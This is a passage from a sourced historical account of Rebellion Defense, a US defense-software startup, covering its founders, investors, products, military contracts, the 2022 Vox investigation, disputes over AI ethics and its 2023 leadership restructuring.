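# Rebellion Defense: founding, contracts and changes of leadership, 2019 to 2026

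## The founders, their backers and the case for the company, 2019 to 2021

Rebellion Defense is an American company that set out to sell software, much of it using artificial intelligence, to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies. Chris Lynch, Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis founded it in 2019, with headquarters in Washington, D.C. All three had worked in government, and Lynch had spent the previous four years running a small team of technologists inside the Pentagon. In September 2021 investors valued the company at $1.15 billion. A critical press investigation appeared in 2022, and a new chief executive took over in 2023. By 2026 the business using the Rebellion name made radars and sensors.

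### The Defense Digital Service

Ash Carter, then the US defense secretary, brought Lynch to the Pentagon in 2015 to start the Defense Digital Service (DDS). Lynch had worked at Microsoft and founded startups, and had no real connection to the military or government. Defense One's *Pentagon's Digital Guru Chris Lynch to Depart* (2019) quotes Carter as saying he wanted someone with this background because the department had few good ways of using the technology industry's inventions, and its bureaucracy might lose a useful idea by being too slow to pay for it.

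DDS belonged to the United States Digital Service, a White House team that the Obama administration created after the botched launch of healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website. Engineers from private companies joined for temporary tours as civil servants and then went back. DDS was still small in October 2020, with 82 engineers, data scientists and computer scientists, according to MilitarySpot's *‘SWAT Team of Nerds’ Tackles Tough Tech Challenges* (2020). Lynch's successor thought its big advantage was reporting directly to the defense secretary.

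The best-known DDS project was Hack the Pentagon, a bug bounty program that rewarded outside hackers for finding security flaws. It began with the department's public websites, and versions for the Army, the Marines and the Air Force followed. By April 2019 the hackers had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, by DDS's own count. The count isn't broken down by severity, so it is better evidence that the method worked than of how much safer the department became. Nix (2019), in *Pentagon’s designer of $10 billion JEDI cloud is stepping down*, also describes work on electronic records to replace paper ones for recruits and on a new system for coordinating military families' moves. This work was less exciting but probably mattered a good deal to the people it affected.

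The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, was much larger and more disputed. The planned contract was worth up to $10 billion and would move large amounts of Pentagon data onto one commercial cloud (storage and computing power rented from an outside company). DDS helped draft the requirements. Because a single bidder would win everything, a group of technology companies urged the department in 2018 to split the work. Officials answered that making multiple awards under existing law would be too slow. A private detective firm then offered Washington reporters a dossier suggesting that officials had rigged the bidding in Amazon's favor, and Oracle sued that December, partly over the role of a former Amazon employee who had worked at DDS.

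None of the inquiries confirmed the accusations. Defense One and Nextgov, a news site on government technology, investigated the dossier and found no evidence for its claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and an internal Pentagon investigation both concluded that the Amazon connections had not compromised the contract. But the litigation dragged on, and JEDI, the biggest project Lynch started in government, never came into use. The Pentagon had cancelled it by the time Nextgov published *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* in 2021.

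Lynch had left DDS well before that. The Pentagon announced his departure on April 23, 2019 (Doubleday, 2019, *DDS gets new director as Lynch steps down*), and Brett Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, replaced him. DDS had called itself the Rebel Alliance, after the heroes of *Star Wars*, from its beginnings (FedScoop, 2018, *Defense Digital Service, Army Cyber Command expand partnership with workspace ‘Tatooine’*), and the name of Lynch's new company continued the theme.

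### Camarillo and Lewis

Lynch had worked closely with his two co-founders for several years. Camarillo, a lawyer, came from US Army Cyber Command, the Army headquarters responsible for operations on computer networks. Sources describe her post there differently. Nextgov calls her the command's chief strategist, while FedScoop's *Rebellion Defense military tech startup valued at $1B* calls her its former head of talent. *Army Works to Attract, Retain Top Cyber Talent*, published by the Association of the United States Army while she still held the job, gives her fullest title, executive director of talent acquisition and management strategy, and deserves the most weight. The other descriptions fit that title well enough if "strategist" refers to a strategy for finding and keeping people, since all the work described in the Association's article concerned that.

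Much of that work was done through DDS. In 2017 the two organisations began a pilot program called Jyn Erso (another *Star Wars* name). Small teams of technically trained soldiers worked beside DDS engineers in unclassified, startup-like rooms, using commercial tools. One team built a low-cost software system for countering commercial drones. A related experiment cut a training course for some cyber soldiers from six months to 12 weeks. In October 2018 the partners opened a workspace called Tatooine in Augusta, Georgia, so that soldiers could join without moving to Washington.

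It is hard to say how much of this Camarillo designed. *Army Cyber Command, Defense Digital Service expanding partnership for cyber innovation, capabilities* (Vandermaarel, 2018), the Army's own account of the opening, quotes Lynch and the commanding general but does not mention her. She told a national commission on public service that technical people stay where they have a purpose and where someone acknowledges their contribution, and that junior staff most lacked senior mentors, further training and the resources to do their jobs. She also said that the government lacked certain technical skills and had to go to Silicon Valley for them.

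Her first role at Rebellion seems to have continued this. She was head of talent for two years, according to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022), which would be from the founding to about 2021. Vox does not describe her duties, but the title suggests recruitment, a central job at a company that meant to win by hiring better engineers than its rivals. Vox also lists her as a board member.

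Lewis had a background in British defence intelligence and had worked at the Ministry of Defence. He had also been deputy director of the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees the UK government's online services, and had worked at Improbable, a British technology startup valued at over a billion dollars. In *Inside the rise of Rebellion Defence, the British-American defence and security unicorn*, a profile by the London innovation company Plexal, he said that traditional defence contractors could not keep up with the pace of technological change. He intended Rebellion to work in both Britain and the United States from the outset.

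### Why software engineers should work on defense

The founders made their pitch in the aftermath of a staff revolt at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to label and sort drone footage. Thousands of employees protested in 2018 after learning that Google was working on the program, and the company did not renew its contract. Lynch thought Google should have defended the military's mission more firmly when its staff objected. According to Vox, an early Rebellion pitch deck described the company as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'".

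He had been making part of the argument since his time at DDS. At the Augusta opening, he said that technology had become "the new domain for warfare", according to Defense One's *Welcome to Tatooine, the US Army’s Newest Cyber Training Space* (2018). Garamone had earlier quoted him in *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members* as saying that bureaucracy did not hinder America's adversaries in hacking and security.

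All three founders gave the fullest statement of the case for the company in a 2019 Defense One interview, *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*. Lynch argued that the technologies the Pentagon will rely on over the next twenty years will come from people who may never enlist or take a federal job. The department knew plenty of companies to call for some kinds of work, but it was unclear whom it should call for AI. Someone therefore had to create a workplace that such engineers would choose over the big technology firms, and where they could be proud of their work without constantly debating whether to work with the military at all. Lewis described a Stanford graduate's choice as one between optimising food delivery and helping to defend democracy.

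The interviewer remarked that this sounded like DDS with more people and venture capital. Lynch more or less agreed about the people. He said a company could also start a new product line whenever it saw a technology that could help, without the rules that bind a government department. In conventional defense contracting, the military often specifies what it wants and pays a contractor to develop it. Rebellion would build products with its investors' money and then sell them, so the company would choose what to build and the investors would bear the cost of a wrong guess. Lynch expected to show results after one to three months, while the Pentagon was used to waiting years.

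He also wanted the company to stay independent long enough to go public or at least grow large, though he welcomed investment in startups by big contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Camarillo said more bluntly that buying a startup does not turn a contractor into a software company, because the people who could develop the technology further do not come with it.

The decision to sell only to defense and security customers was the most contentious part of the case. Investors had generally preferred "dual-use" companies, whose products also have civilian buyers. In 2019 Lynch still said commercial sales were an opportunity for later. By 2021 his position had hardened, and he told Nextgov that he and his co-founders did not understand why anyone expected technology companies to be dual-use. He said venture firms that professed an interest in national security without investing in it were "part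 of the problem". Lewis said he would rather fail with the government as his only customer than go dual-use, because chasing commercial clients had distracted other companies and left the defense market badly served.

Some investors thought this was plainly wrong. Joseph Malchow, founding partner of the investment group Hanover, later told Vox that companies "made for Pentagon" do not work and were never going to. The founders' own remarks give good reason for this worry. Lynch pointed out that a commercial software firm can take a credit card payment on its first day, whereas a company selling to the Pentagon must first master the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the general rules for government purchasing), the department's own procedures for acquiring systems, and the special agreements that allow exceptions to them. Lewis said Rebellion's sales cycle could last up to a year and a half.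 If a product takes three months to build, the company may wait another fifteen to be paid for it, and without civilian customers it has little other income in the meantime.

DDS had not faced this problem in the same form, because it worked inside the department, on the department's budget, with a direct line to the secretary. Rebellion could adopt the same casual dress and hire the same sort of engineer, but it had to sell through the procurement system that Lynch had found so slow. He and Lewis both answered that the company needed "patient capital", meaning investors prepared to wait, and Lynch cited SpaceX as a company that had made headway in defense with such investors.

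Because Rebellion depended on one kind of customer, it also depended on that customer for data. Machine learning systems need large, clean and relevant datasets, and in national security the government holds the best ones. Lewis said Rebellion used open-source and private-sector data instead, including commercial satellite data, which could replace much of what government satellites collect. He still wanted the UK to make more of its own data available to startups. He also thought officials should use "fewer policymakers and more engineers" to check whether a supplier's AI did what the supplier claimed, and should ask whether a task needed machine learning at all.

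Rebellion relied on staff discussions to address the kind of ethical objections that had caused trouble at Google. Lynch told Nextgov that staff met every month to talk about what kinds of project they would refuse, and Nextgov reported that no single set of ethical principles governed the products. This looks like a weak safeguard, but it may have seemed enough to the founders because anyone who joined a defense-only company had already accepted defense work, the issue that divided Google.

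### The investors and the 2021 round

The company raised money in two main rounds. Lynch described the first in the 2019 interview. The second, in September 2021, was a Series B, the usual name for a startup's second large round of venture funding. The following summary combines his account with FedScoop's list of the 2021 investors.

| Investor | 2019 | September 2021 | Board member |
|---|---|---|---|
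| Venrock | Co-led the round | Co-led the round | None named |
| Innovation Endeavors | Co-led the round | Took part | Eric Schmidt, by 2019 |
| Founders Fund | Took part | Not named | None named |
| Insight Partners | Not named | Co-led the round | Nick Sinai, joining in 2021 |
| Lupa Systems | Not named | Took part | James Murdoch, by September 2021 |
| Declaration Partners | Not named | Took part | None named |

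Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the founding partner of Innovation Endeavors. Murdoch, from the media family, ran Lupa Systems. Sinai had been the US government's deputy chief technology officer under Obama and was a senior adviser at Insight. Founders Fund was Peter Thiel and Sean Parker's firm. The group was unusually prominent for a two-year-old company, and its closeness to government later drew criticism.

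Lupa's involvement probably goes back further than the table suggests. Ben FitzGerald, a Lupa partner who later became Rebellion's chief executive, began working with the company in 2019 as an early investor and board participant, according to Rebellion Defense's *Our Team*. Kleiner Perkins, another Silicon Valley venture firm sometimes listed among the company's backers, is not named in either the 2019 interview or FedScoop's list. It may have been one of the unnamed investors Lynch mentioned in 2019, but the date and size of any investment are unknown.

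Plexal's profile dates the company's $11.3 million in seed funding, a startup's earliest outside investment, to January 2019, but Lynch ran DDS until late April. The profile appeared more than two years after the January date, so the amount may well be right and the month wrong.

The 2021 round is better documented. The headline of Axios' *Rebellion Defense raises $150 million at $1 billion valuation* (2021), dated September 15, gives the valuation as $1 billion, whereas Nextgov gives $1.15 billion. The two figures agree if Axios was using the pre-money valuation, meaning what investors agree a company is worth before their new money is added:

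$1 billion (pre-money) + $150 million (new money) = $1.15 billion

On those numbers, the buyers of the new shares received about 13 percent of the company. The percentage is approximate because FedScoop and Nextgov both reported that the company raised "more than" $150 million. Neither gave a revenue figure, so the valuation is best read as a measure of what investors expected from the company. Axios saw the deal as a sign of "a new mindset among venture capitalists, who long avoided defense startups". Lynch told Nextgov that his backers had previously invested in dual-use companies but never in a startup with a purely military focus.

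Rebellion had about 160 employees at the time. Lynch planned to hire a couple of hundred more, most of them software engineers. Lewis intended to spend his share of the new money on engineering teams in both countries and on developing the company's intelligence products faster. According to Plexal, however, the pace of growth still depended largely on the government.

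## First products, government ties and the Vox investigation, 2020 to 2022

Rebellion's founders described their products to investors before the products existed. Jonathan Guyer, who later investigated the company for Vox, quoted an early pitch deck in *The American Prospect* around January 2021. The founders planned three "labs" to work on AI for the military and policing, the protection of large data systems, and what Guyer called the ultimate antivirus system. They expected each lab to be worth billions of dollars. Lynch was vaguer in public, telling Defense One in 2019 that the company was interested in AI, machine learning, computer vision and software that could process very large data sets.

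### Iris, Nova and Dispatch

Most of the company's descriptions of its products date from early 2023 or later, so they may flatter the earlier versions.

Iris took in large amounts of intelligence data and was supposed to help military analysts find threats in it. In a March 2023 release, Rebellion Defense called it a suite for "comprehensive battlespace awareness", which means knowing who and what is where in an area of fighting. Lynch argued in the release that people could hardly process so much data any more. Iris would sort it, leaving analysts and commanders to draw the conclusions. Vox gave Iris a much larger role, describing it as software that "automates decision-making with AI".

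Nova attacked a customer's own computer systems, with the customer's agreement, as a real intruder would. Rebellion Defense's product page says Nova copies the latest techniques of "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled groups, often working for governments, that break into a network and stay there. Nova ran the attacks automatically, varied them as adversaries changed their habits, and showed the customer which weaknesses an attacker could use and which of them would do most harm to a mission. In a February 2023 company release, Lynch said Nova let an organisation do this testing in-house, faster and with fewer resources.

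Rebellion also had a product called Dispatch. InfluenceWatch, a partisan site, summarised the company's page about it in January 2023. According to that summary, Dispatch took in a mission's goals, the forces available and the conditions around them, rated possible plans by their chance of success, and automatically assigned tasks to the forces involved. The summary may be unreliable, because the same site wrongly described Nova as a test of a country's defenses against military attack. If it is right about Dispatch, this product came closer to making battlefield decisions than Iris or Nova did.

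### Contracts before 2023

On November 4, 2020, the Air Force awarded Rebellion, which had about 85 employees, a contract with a ceiling of $950 million. The contract was for the Advanced Battle Management System, a planned network for passing data between sensors and weapons. According to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force awards ABMS contracts to another 24 vendors*, 24 companies, including Microsoft, received the same terms that day, bringing the total to 93. The Air Force guaranteed each company only $1,000 over five years, and to earn more, they would have to compete for later orders. If all 93 had reached the ceiling, the Air Force would have paid about $88 billion, far more than the $3.3 billion it had requested for the whole system.

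Guyer thought it could grow into Rebellion's biggest award. The rest of this table lists the contracts that Vox described two years later, none of which is an order under that award.

| Buyer | Date | Amount | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, Advanced Battle Management System | November 4, 2020 | $1,000 minimum, $950 million ceiling | Right to compete for orders | No known order |
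| Project Maven (subcontract) | Early 2021 | $700,000 | Analysing captured enemy material, such as phone data | Rebellion stopped work, according to two former employees |
| Related to Project Maven | Unknown | $650,000 | Colorizing satellite images so that AI can label them more easily | Work continuing in December 2022 |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Unknown | $600,000 | Similar work on images | Pentagon ended it after a failed experiment, according to a former senior official; Rebellion disputes this |
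| Special Operations Command (subcontract) | Unknown | $633,600 | Modernising surveillance systems | Unknown |
| Naval Postgraduate School, Special Operations Command and Air Force | Unknown | Unknown | Nova licences | In use or on trial; accounts differ |

The Maven subcontract best fitted the founders' original pitch, but it went badly. Rebellion pledged resources worth five to six times the $700,000 it would earn, or roughly $3.5 million to $4.2 million, hoping that success would bring in other government customers. Former employees told Vox that the developers were frustrated by the terms and by how little data they could see. The company seems to have had trouble getting government data even with a contract. A spokesperson said that Rebellion did not comment on specific contracts.

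Vox put Rebellion's public US military contracts for 2022 at about $5.5 million. Contracting experts told Vox that a company would eventually need around $100 million of government work to justify a valuation like Rebellion's. BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, had about $16 million that year, and the software company Two Six Technologies had about $105 million. Rebellion responded that it had "paying customers across all of our products" and was growing rapidly, but did not name the customers or the products that brought in the money.

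The $5.5 million may understate Rebellion's sales because it counts only public US contracts, leaving out any classified work and any sales abroad. Even so, it comes to only about $18,000 for each of the roughly 300 people the company employed by September 2022. Unless the uncounted sales were many times larger, investors were paying most of the salaries. The company's archived news list for the second half of 2022 contains interviews, opinion pieces and press coverage, but no announcement of a US contract.

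### Ties to the Biden transition and the White House

Two Rebellion employees served on the incoming Biden administration's agency review teams in November 2020. The Biden-Harris Transition (2020) said the teams would evaluate the operations of federal agencies so that the new administration could lead from its first day. The full list, in Talking Points Memo's *Biden-Harris Transition Names Agency Review Teams*, puts Victor Garcia on the 23-member Defense Department team and David Holmes on the four-member Social Security team. Air & Space Forces Magazine also named Garcia. Guyer reported that Holmes was on the Education Department team as well, but that team's list does not include him. Both men were volunteers, and it is unclear whether Rebellion kept paying them.

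The appointments surprised people in Washington. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, told Guyer it was odd for a year-old startup to have two employees on a presidential transition. Glueck was not a neutral observer, since Oracle had sued over JEDI. An employee of CACI International served on the Pentagon team and one from the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls served on the intelligence team, so Guyer was not quite right that no major defense contractor was on the list. Rebellion still stood out because it was far smaller than either company.

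Kathleen Hicks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, led Garcia's team. In 2020 Rebellion had also helped fund a CSIS task force that urged the government to use more machine learning in collecting and analysing intelligence, the sort of software Rebellion sold. Hicks was a senior adviser to the task force and Avril Haines was its co-chair. Biden then chose Hicks for the Pentagon's second-highest post and Haines as director of national intelligence. A CSIS spokesperson defended the independence of the institute's scholars.

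Guyer went further and wrote that Rebellion won government awards partly because of this research, but he did not link the research to any particular award. The Air Force contract he considered the company's biggest came from the Trump administration's Pentagon six days before the transition announced its teams, so Garcia's appointment cannot explain it.

David Recordon moved between Rebellion and the government. He had been the first director of White House information technology under Obama and then ran infrastructure and security at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organisation. He advised Rebellion in its early days. According to ExecutiveGov, he was deputy chief technology officer of the Biden transition, and in January 2021 he became the White House's director of technology. He returned to Rebellion as chief technology officer in September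 2022. His White House post was in the office that handles management and administration, and neither of Guyer's articles connects him to a purchase from Rebellion. Hiring him probably gave the company knowledge of how government technology works and whom to call about it.

Several other hires had also worked in government. Bob Daigle, who became Rebellion's chief operations officer, had directed the Pentagon office that evaluates the cost of military programs until 2019. Tony Ierardi, its chief of staff, had retired as a lieutenant general that autumn. Jane Lee had advised Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, on government spending. Ash Carter, the former defense secretary, was an adviser. The founders advertised such connections. Their pitch deck promoted Camarillo's "present leadership role in U.S. Army Cyber Command", and she still had her Army job while they were raising money.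 One venture capitalist, who asked Guyer not to name him, thought the pitch was weak because he saw no new product in it, only knowledge of the Pentagon and relationships with senior officers.

### Eric Schmidt's two roles

Schmidt's position raised harder questions. He had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and from 2018 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it on AI. In both posts he pressed the government to adopt more AI. His venture firm invested in Rebellion about a month after he left Google's parent company in June 2019, and he joined Rebellion's board. The company's website had no biography of him, and the link beside his photograph led to his official Defense Innovation Board profile.

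John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told Guyer that this looked like an obvious conflict of interest because Schmidt had many financial reasons to want the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively. Winters (2022), also at EPIC, renewed the criticism after Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office.

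Schmidt had been telling the Pentagon to use AI since the Obama years, before Rebellion existed, so his opinions can't have come from the investment. He also disclosed his interests in a 38-page filing, while most other commissioners filed between seven and eleven pages. The commission's vice chair, Bob Work, said its members watched for conflicts and kept discussion away from particular companies' commercial interests. Even with these steps, Schmidt stood to make money if the government took his advice, however sincerely he gave it. The evidence supports a conflict of interest but does not show that anyone acted on it. Guyer's reporting contains no instance of Schmidt stepping in to win Rebellion a contract, and Schmidt and the company both declined to be interviewed.

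### The Vox investigation

Vox published Guyer's longer investigation in December 2022. He had spoken to seven former employees, all on condition of anonymity. One was an engineer, but the article gives no job titles for the others, so it is hard to judge how much each of them knew about sales or classified work. Guyer also quoted a former senior Pentagon official, an investor and several outside researchers, and he put the allegations to S.Y. Lee, a Rebellion spokesperson.

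Vox based part of the article on the pitch deck, a confidential product overview from 2021 and the previously unpublished Special Operations Command contract, and it used LinkedIn and the company's website to trace departures. The claims about how well the products worked and how managers treated people depend almost entirely on the former employees. The article has at least one error, a sentence that dates the 2021 funding round to 2022, though the year is right elsewhere.

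Two of the seven said the products were still not ready for the market. The engineer said Rebellion didn't really have any AI products, and another former employee said it had AI but none of it was valuable. Part of the complaint was about calling the products AI when many of them relied on ordinary data processing. Rebellion called its technology "proven". Three former employees agreed with the company that Nova worked. Two said the US military was not using any Rebellion product in field operations, which the company disputed. Nova's licence sales don't show whether the military was using it in the field, because a buyer like the Naval Postgraduate School, a university, may want software for teaching or research.

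Sources made a more serious allegation to Vox, that staff had shared classified material on Slack and in Google documents, neither of which was secured for it. Lee denied this and said Rebellion "strictly complies with applicable government regulations". The article includes no document or official finding that would settle the dispute.

Former employees described a cliquish company in which criticism was unwelcome. One said that people who disturbed the "echo chamber" were fired, despite the company's official values of transparency and empathy. Rebellion replied that 70 percent of employees in an anonymous survey felt they could speak their minds without fear of negative consequences. The other 30 percent did not say this, and a staff survey misses anyone who has already left. Former staff also said it demoralised them to learn at a company meeting that Camarillo, then head of talent, was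 in a relationship with Lynch. The relationship had begun before they founded the company.

Several employees said managers ignored women's views in meetings, and two said managers let remarks bordering on racism go unchallenged. Others said that Lynch often skipped events for Juneteenth and Black History Month, and that the board, apart from Camarillo, seemed to be all white men. Lee said that Lynch and other leaders supported such events and that the company did not condone inappropriate behaviour. Rebellion added that 80 percent of its product leaders came from underrepresented groups. If accurate, that figure is a reasonable answer to a complaint about who led product teams, but it does not cover the board.

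In the autumn of 2022 Rebellion dismissed most of its UK staff, and Lewis changed his title on LinkedIn from UK chair to co-founder. The company's website no longer listed Daigle. An engineer who had served on the Biden transition left military contracting, and Rebellion laid off the manager it had advertised as leader of its diversity council. A larger restructuring followed in 2023.

Vox also cited LinkedIn data showing a median employee tenure of about a year. This is weaker evidence of trouble than it looks, because Rebellion had grown from about 160 employees in September 2021 to about 300 a year later. Even if nobody had left, nearly half the staff would have been there for less than a year, and the median tenure would have been only a little over a year. The loss of senior people in a single season is much better evidence.

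The harshest comparison came from an anonymous former employee, who said Rebellion was like an early WeWork or Theranos because it kept raising money. Theranos was a blood-testing company whose founder was convicted of defrauding investors. *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022), a Lawfare podcast episode about the Vox story, credited Vox in its introduction with the view that Rebellion was beginning to look less like Apple and more like Theranos. The introduction was commenting on the former employee's remark. Vox did not report that Rebellion had defrauded anyone, and the comparison with Theranos is a poor one because Rebellion had a working security product that several military buyers had licensed.

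### The dispute over ethics

Rebellion had no single set of ethical principles for its products in 2021, but by December 2022 it had a page of them. It sent the page to Vox in response to former employees who said it was developing military technology without ethical limits. In a later copy of the page, the company promises to protect democracy and the rule of law, to pursue deterrence over escalation, and to build software that people can understand, control and switch off. It also commits to the Pentagon's principles for AI. InfluenceWatch found the promise about democracy and the commitment to the Pentagon's principles on the page in January 2023, so at least those parts were there within weeks of the Vox article.

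The Pentagon's principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* recommended them, and the Defense Department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* announced their formal adoption. A supplier that follows them is therefore promising to meet a standard its main customer already has. That promise has some value, but it does little to answer the question Rebellion's staff were asking.

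One former employee told Vox that staff had asked for pledges not to sell to law enforcement or to the Saudis, and that managers would not take a firm position. Others were unhappy that the company had not ruled out agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The worry about police forces was natural because the original pitch deck had included policing. Rebellion's principles deal mainly with how to design and test software. The company says it will press customers to behave lawfully and ethically, but it excludes no customer by name. Elsewhere on its website, it said it worked with the United States, the United Kingdom and "allied nations", without listing the allies.

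The other disagreement was over how much the software would decide. According to Vox, Rebellion had claimed that it would ultimately build software capable of making battlefield decisions, and Vox warned that this could lead to algorithms with lethal power. Vox does not quote the claim, and the comparisons with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, are its own. Rebellion's stated position is that its products summarise data so that people have more time to deliberate, and that humans should have "ultimate control". The two accounts are closer than they sound, because an officer who can cancel any order still has ultimate control over a system that hands out tasks automatically, as Dispatch reportedly did. The value of that control depends on how long the officer has to check the recommendation and whether he or she can see the reasons for it. The principles call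 for explainable software but set no minimum time for a human decision.

Some former employees objected to what they were already building. To demonstrate its facial recognition software, Rebellion kept a large board of faces in the office. It included celebrities, Santa Claus and Osama bin Laden, but most of the faces belonged to people of color, many of them Middle Eastern. One former employee noticed that they looked more like the people on the board than like the colleagues standing around it, and felt "gross" about the work. Merve Hickok, an AI ethicist at the University of Michigan, told Vox that teams without enough diversity risk building existing inequalities into their systems and deepening them. Rebellion's principles commit it to testing data and models for bias.

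Jathan Sadowski, a technology researcher at Monash University, read the 2021 product overview for Vox and found only familiar technology described in military language, nothing revolutionary. He also thought the software might endanger both the soldiers who used it and the people it was used against. Even poor software can be dangerous if an officer trusts it. For example, an image-labelling tool that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one could get the driver killed. We can't judge from the dispute in Vox how likely Rebellion's software was to make such an error, because neither the company nor its critics produced test results.

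## A new chief executive, a restructuring and the UK contract, 2023

Chris Lynch was Rebellion's chief executive at the start of 2023. In May, Barry Sowerwine, a longtime adviser to the company, took over as interim chief executive, and Ben FitzGerald became executive chair, heading the board and helping to run the company. Lynch had left the company by the end of September, and FitzGerald became chief executive on January 1, 2024. In 2023 Rebellion also restructured, filled several other senior posts, and sold software to the British Ministry of Defence, the US Army and the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons.

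### Lynch's departure

Lynch stopped being chief executive on an unknown date between April 4, when Rebellion Defense still quoted him as holding the post, and the end of May, by which time Sowerwine had the job. The fullest account is in Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2023), published that November. Lynch had signalled earlier in the year that he would leave, but he stayed on as interim chief strategy officer and adviser until September 20. It is unclear whether he or the board first announced the change.

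Lynch explained his departure in an email to Defense One, saying that after four and a half years he was "ready to tackle new endeavors" that would give the military the best technology. He added that he was still one of Rebellion's largest shareholders and was excited about its new leadership. This doesn't explain much, since founders tend to write such things whether they chose to leave or the board forced them out. His shares also gave him a financial reason to speak well of his successors. When the company announced its next permanent chief executive in December, it did not mention Lynch.

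He stepped down as chief executive about five months after Vox published its investigation, but the timing alone doesn't show that the article had anything to do with it.

### The restructuring

The company changed much of its management in five months.

| Month in 2023 | Post | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| May | Interim chief executive | Barry Sowerwine |
| May | Executive chair | Ben FitzGerald |
| June | Chief operating officer | Tony Ierardi |
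| August | Interim chief revenue officer | Jon Wolken |
| September | Chief government affairs officer | Jane Lee |
| September | Chief legal officer | Karen Dacres |

Ierardi and Lee already worked at Rebellion. According to his Rebellion Defense biography, Ierardi's last Army post was running the Joint Staff office that reviews what forces and equipment the US military needs and how much money they require. Wolken came from commercial software, where he had been chief revenue officer at Primer AI and an early employee at the data-analysis company Tableau, according to Rebellion Defense's *Jon Wolken*. The new team therefore knew a good deal about how the Pentagon decides what to buy and how to build a sales force, and Rebellion needed both kinds of knowledge.

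In a December 18 release, Rebellion Defense credited Sowerwine with steering the company through "a strategic restructuring". (The release also spells his name Sowerine, but Sowerwine is probably right, because the company used that spelling when quoting him in September.) The company did not give a number of layoffs or say which teams or products the restructuring affected.

The only clue to the size of the change is the company profile on Business Wire, a press release distributor, which lists 100 employees, compared with about 300 in September 2022. But the profile names FitzGerald as chief executive even where it appears beside releases from Lynch's time, so it describes the company at some later date. The drop may also include people who resigned and the British staff whom Rebellion dismissed in the autumn of 2022. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the drop was due to Sowerwine.

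The company also said that business had grown by half under him, though it used two different measures. Defense One reported in November that Rebellion's annual contract value, the amount customers have agreed to pay for a year of the product, had risen by 50 percent. The December release gave the same percentage for annual revenue, the money a company earns during the year. The two can grow at different rates, because a one-year contract signed in December counts in full toward annual contract value but adds very little to that year's revenue.

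Rebellion did not give a starting figure for either. If it started from the roughly $5.5 million in public US military contracts that Vox counted for 2022, 50 percent growth would bring it to about $8.3 million. That is far below the roughly $100 million that contracting experts had mentioned to Vox.

### Camarillo and Lewis

The other two founders' exits are harder to date. Nicole Camarillo was on the board when Vox published its article, but it is not known what executive job, if any, she held in 2023 or when she left. Oliver Lewis changed his LinkedIn title from UK chair to co-founder in the autumn of 2022. Defense One's *Author Archive* also lists him as a co-founder, above an article he and Camarillo wrote about AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The page is undated, and he would still be a co-founder after leaving the company.

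The only exact dates come from Companies House, the British company register, and concern Rebellion's UK subsidiary. The register's *Company Overview for REBELLION DEFENCE LIMITED (11963872)* records that Lewis resigned as a director on November 29, 2022, and that Camarillo and Lynch both resigned on March 25, 2024. Lynch remained a director for six months after his last day at Rebellion, so the date of Camarillo's resignation does not reliably show when she stopped working there. Lewis's resignation also does not show whether he kept some other role in 2023.

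### The UK company and the Ministry of Defence

Lewis had wanted Rebellion to work in both the United States and Britain from the outset. The company register shows that the three founders became directors of its British company, Rebellion Defence Limited, on April 25, 2019, two days after the Pentagon announced that Lynch was leaving DDS. Built In's *Rebellion Defense*, a profile on a jobs website, dates the founding of the whole company to July of that year. The American parent owned all of the British company, whose London office handled sales and engineering, according to Rebellion Defence's *Modern Slavery Act Transparency Statement*.

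In 2021 Rebellion joined NCSC For Startups, a program of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Lewis told Plexal that his team had thought a list of the known vulnerabilities in important national systems would be enough for customers. After talking to the centre's technical architects, they realised that the software also had to rank the problems so that a customer's security staff could decide what to fix first. He said his British security customers had been with him longer than his American ones, but did not name any.

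Most of the UK staff had left by the time Rebellion Defense announced its best-documented British contract. On March 20, 2023, the company said that the Ministry of Defence had bought Iris Extract, part of its Iris suite of data-analysis software. Iris Extract was supposed to pull information out of difficult data sets, load it into a system and process it into a form analysts could use. For example, software of this sort would try to organize the messages, photographs and location records on a captured phone, which an analyst could otherwise spend days opening one by one. Rebellion did not say what data the ministry had in mind, but the task sounds similar to the company's earlier, unhappy work on captured material for Project Maven.

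Charles Forte, the ministry's chief information officer, called Rebellion "a critical addition" to Britain's defence technology sector and praised its working practices. His statement appeared in the company's own release, so it was unlikely to criticise the software. Public support from a named senior official is still better evidence of a real customer than the unnamed "paying customers" Rebellion had mentioned to Vox three months earlier. Rebellion also called this a follow-on contract, which implies that the ministry had bought from it before.

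The price, the length of the contract and the part of the ministry that bought the software are unknown. Forte's job covered information technology for the whole ministry, so his quote does not identify the buyer. Depending on the price, the contract could have paid for an engineering team in London or only for a few licences.

The British company kept operating for a while. Its senior leadership adopted the modern slavery statement in June 2023, and the statement still describes sales and engineering work in London. But the parent company stopped naming the United Kingdom in the closing description of itself in its press releases. Until April, that description mentioned protecting "the United States, the United Kingdom, and our allies". By September, it mentioned helping "the US and its partners". The new wording is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the earlier cuts in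 Britain.

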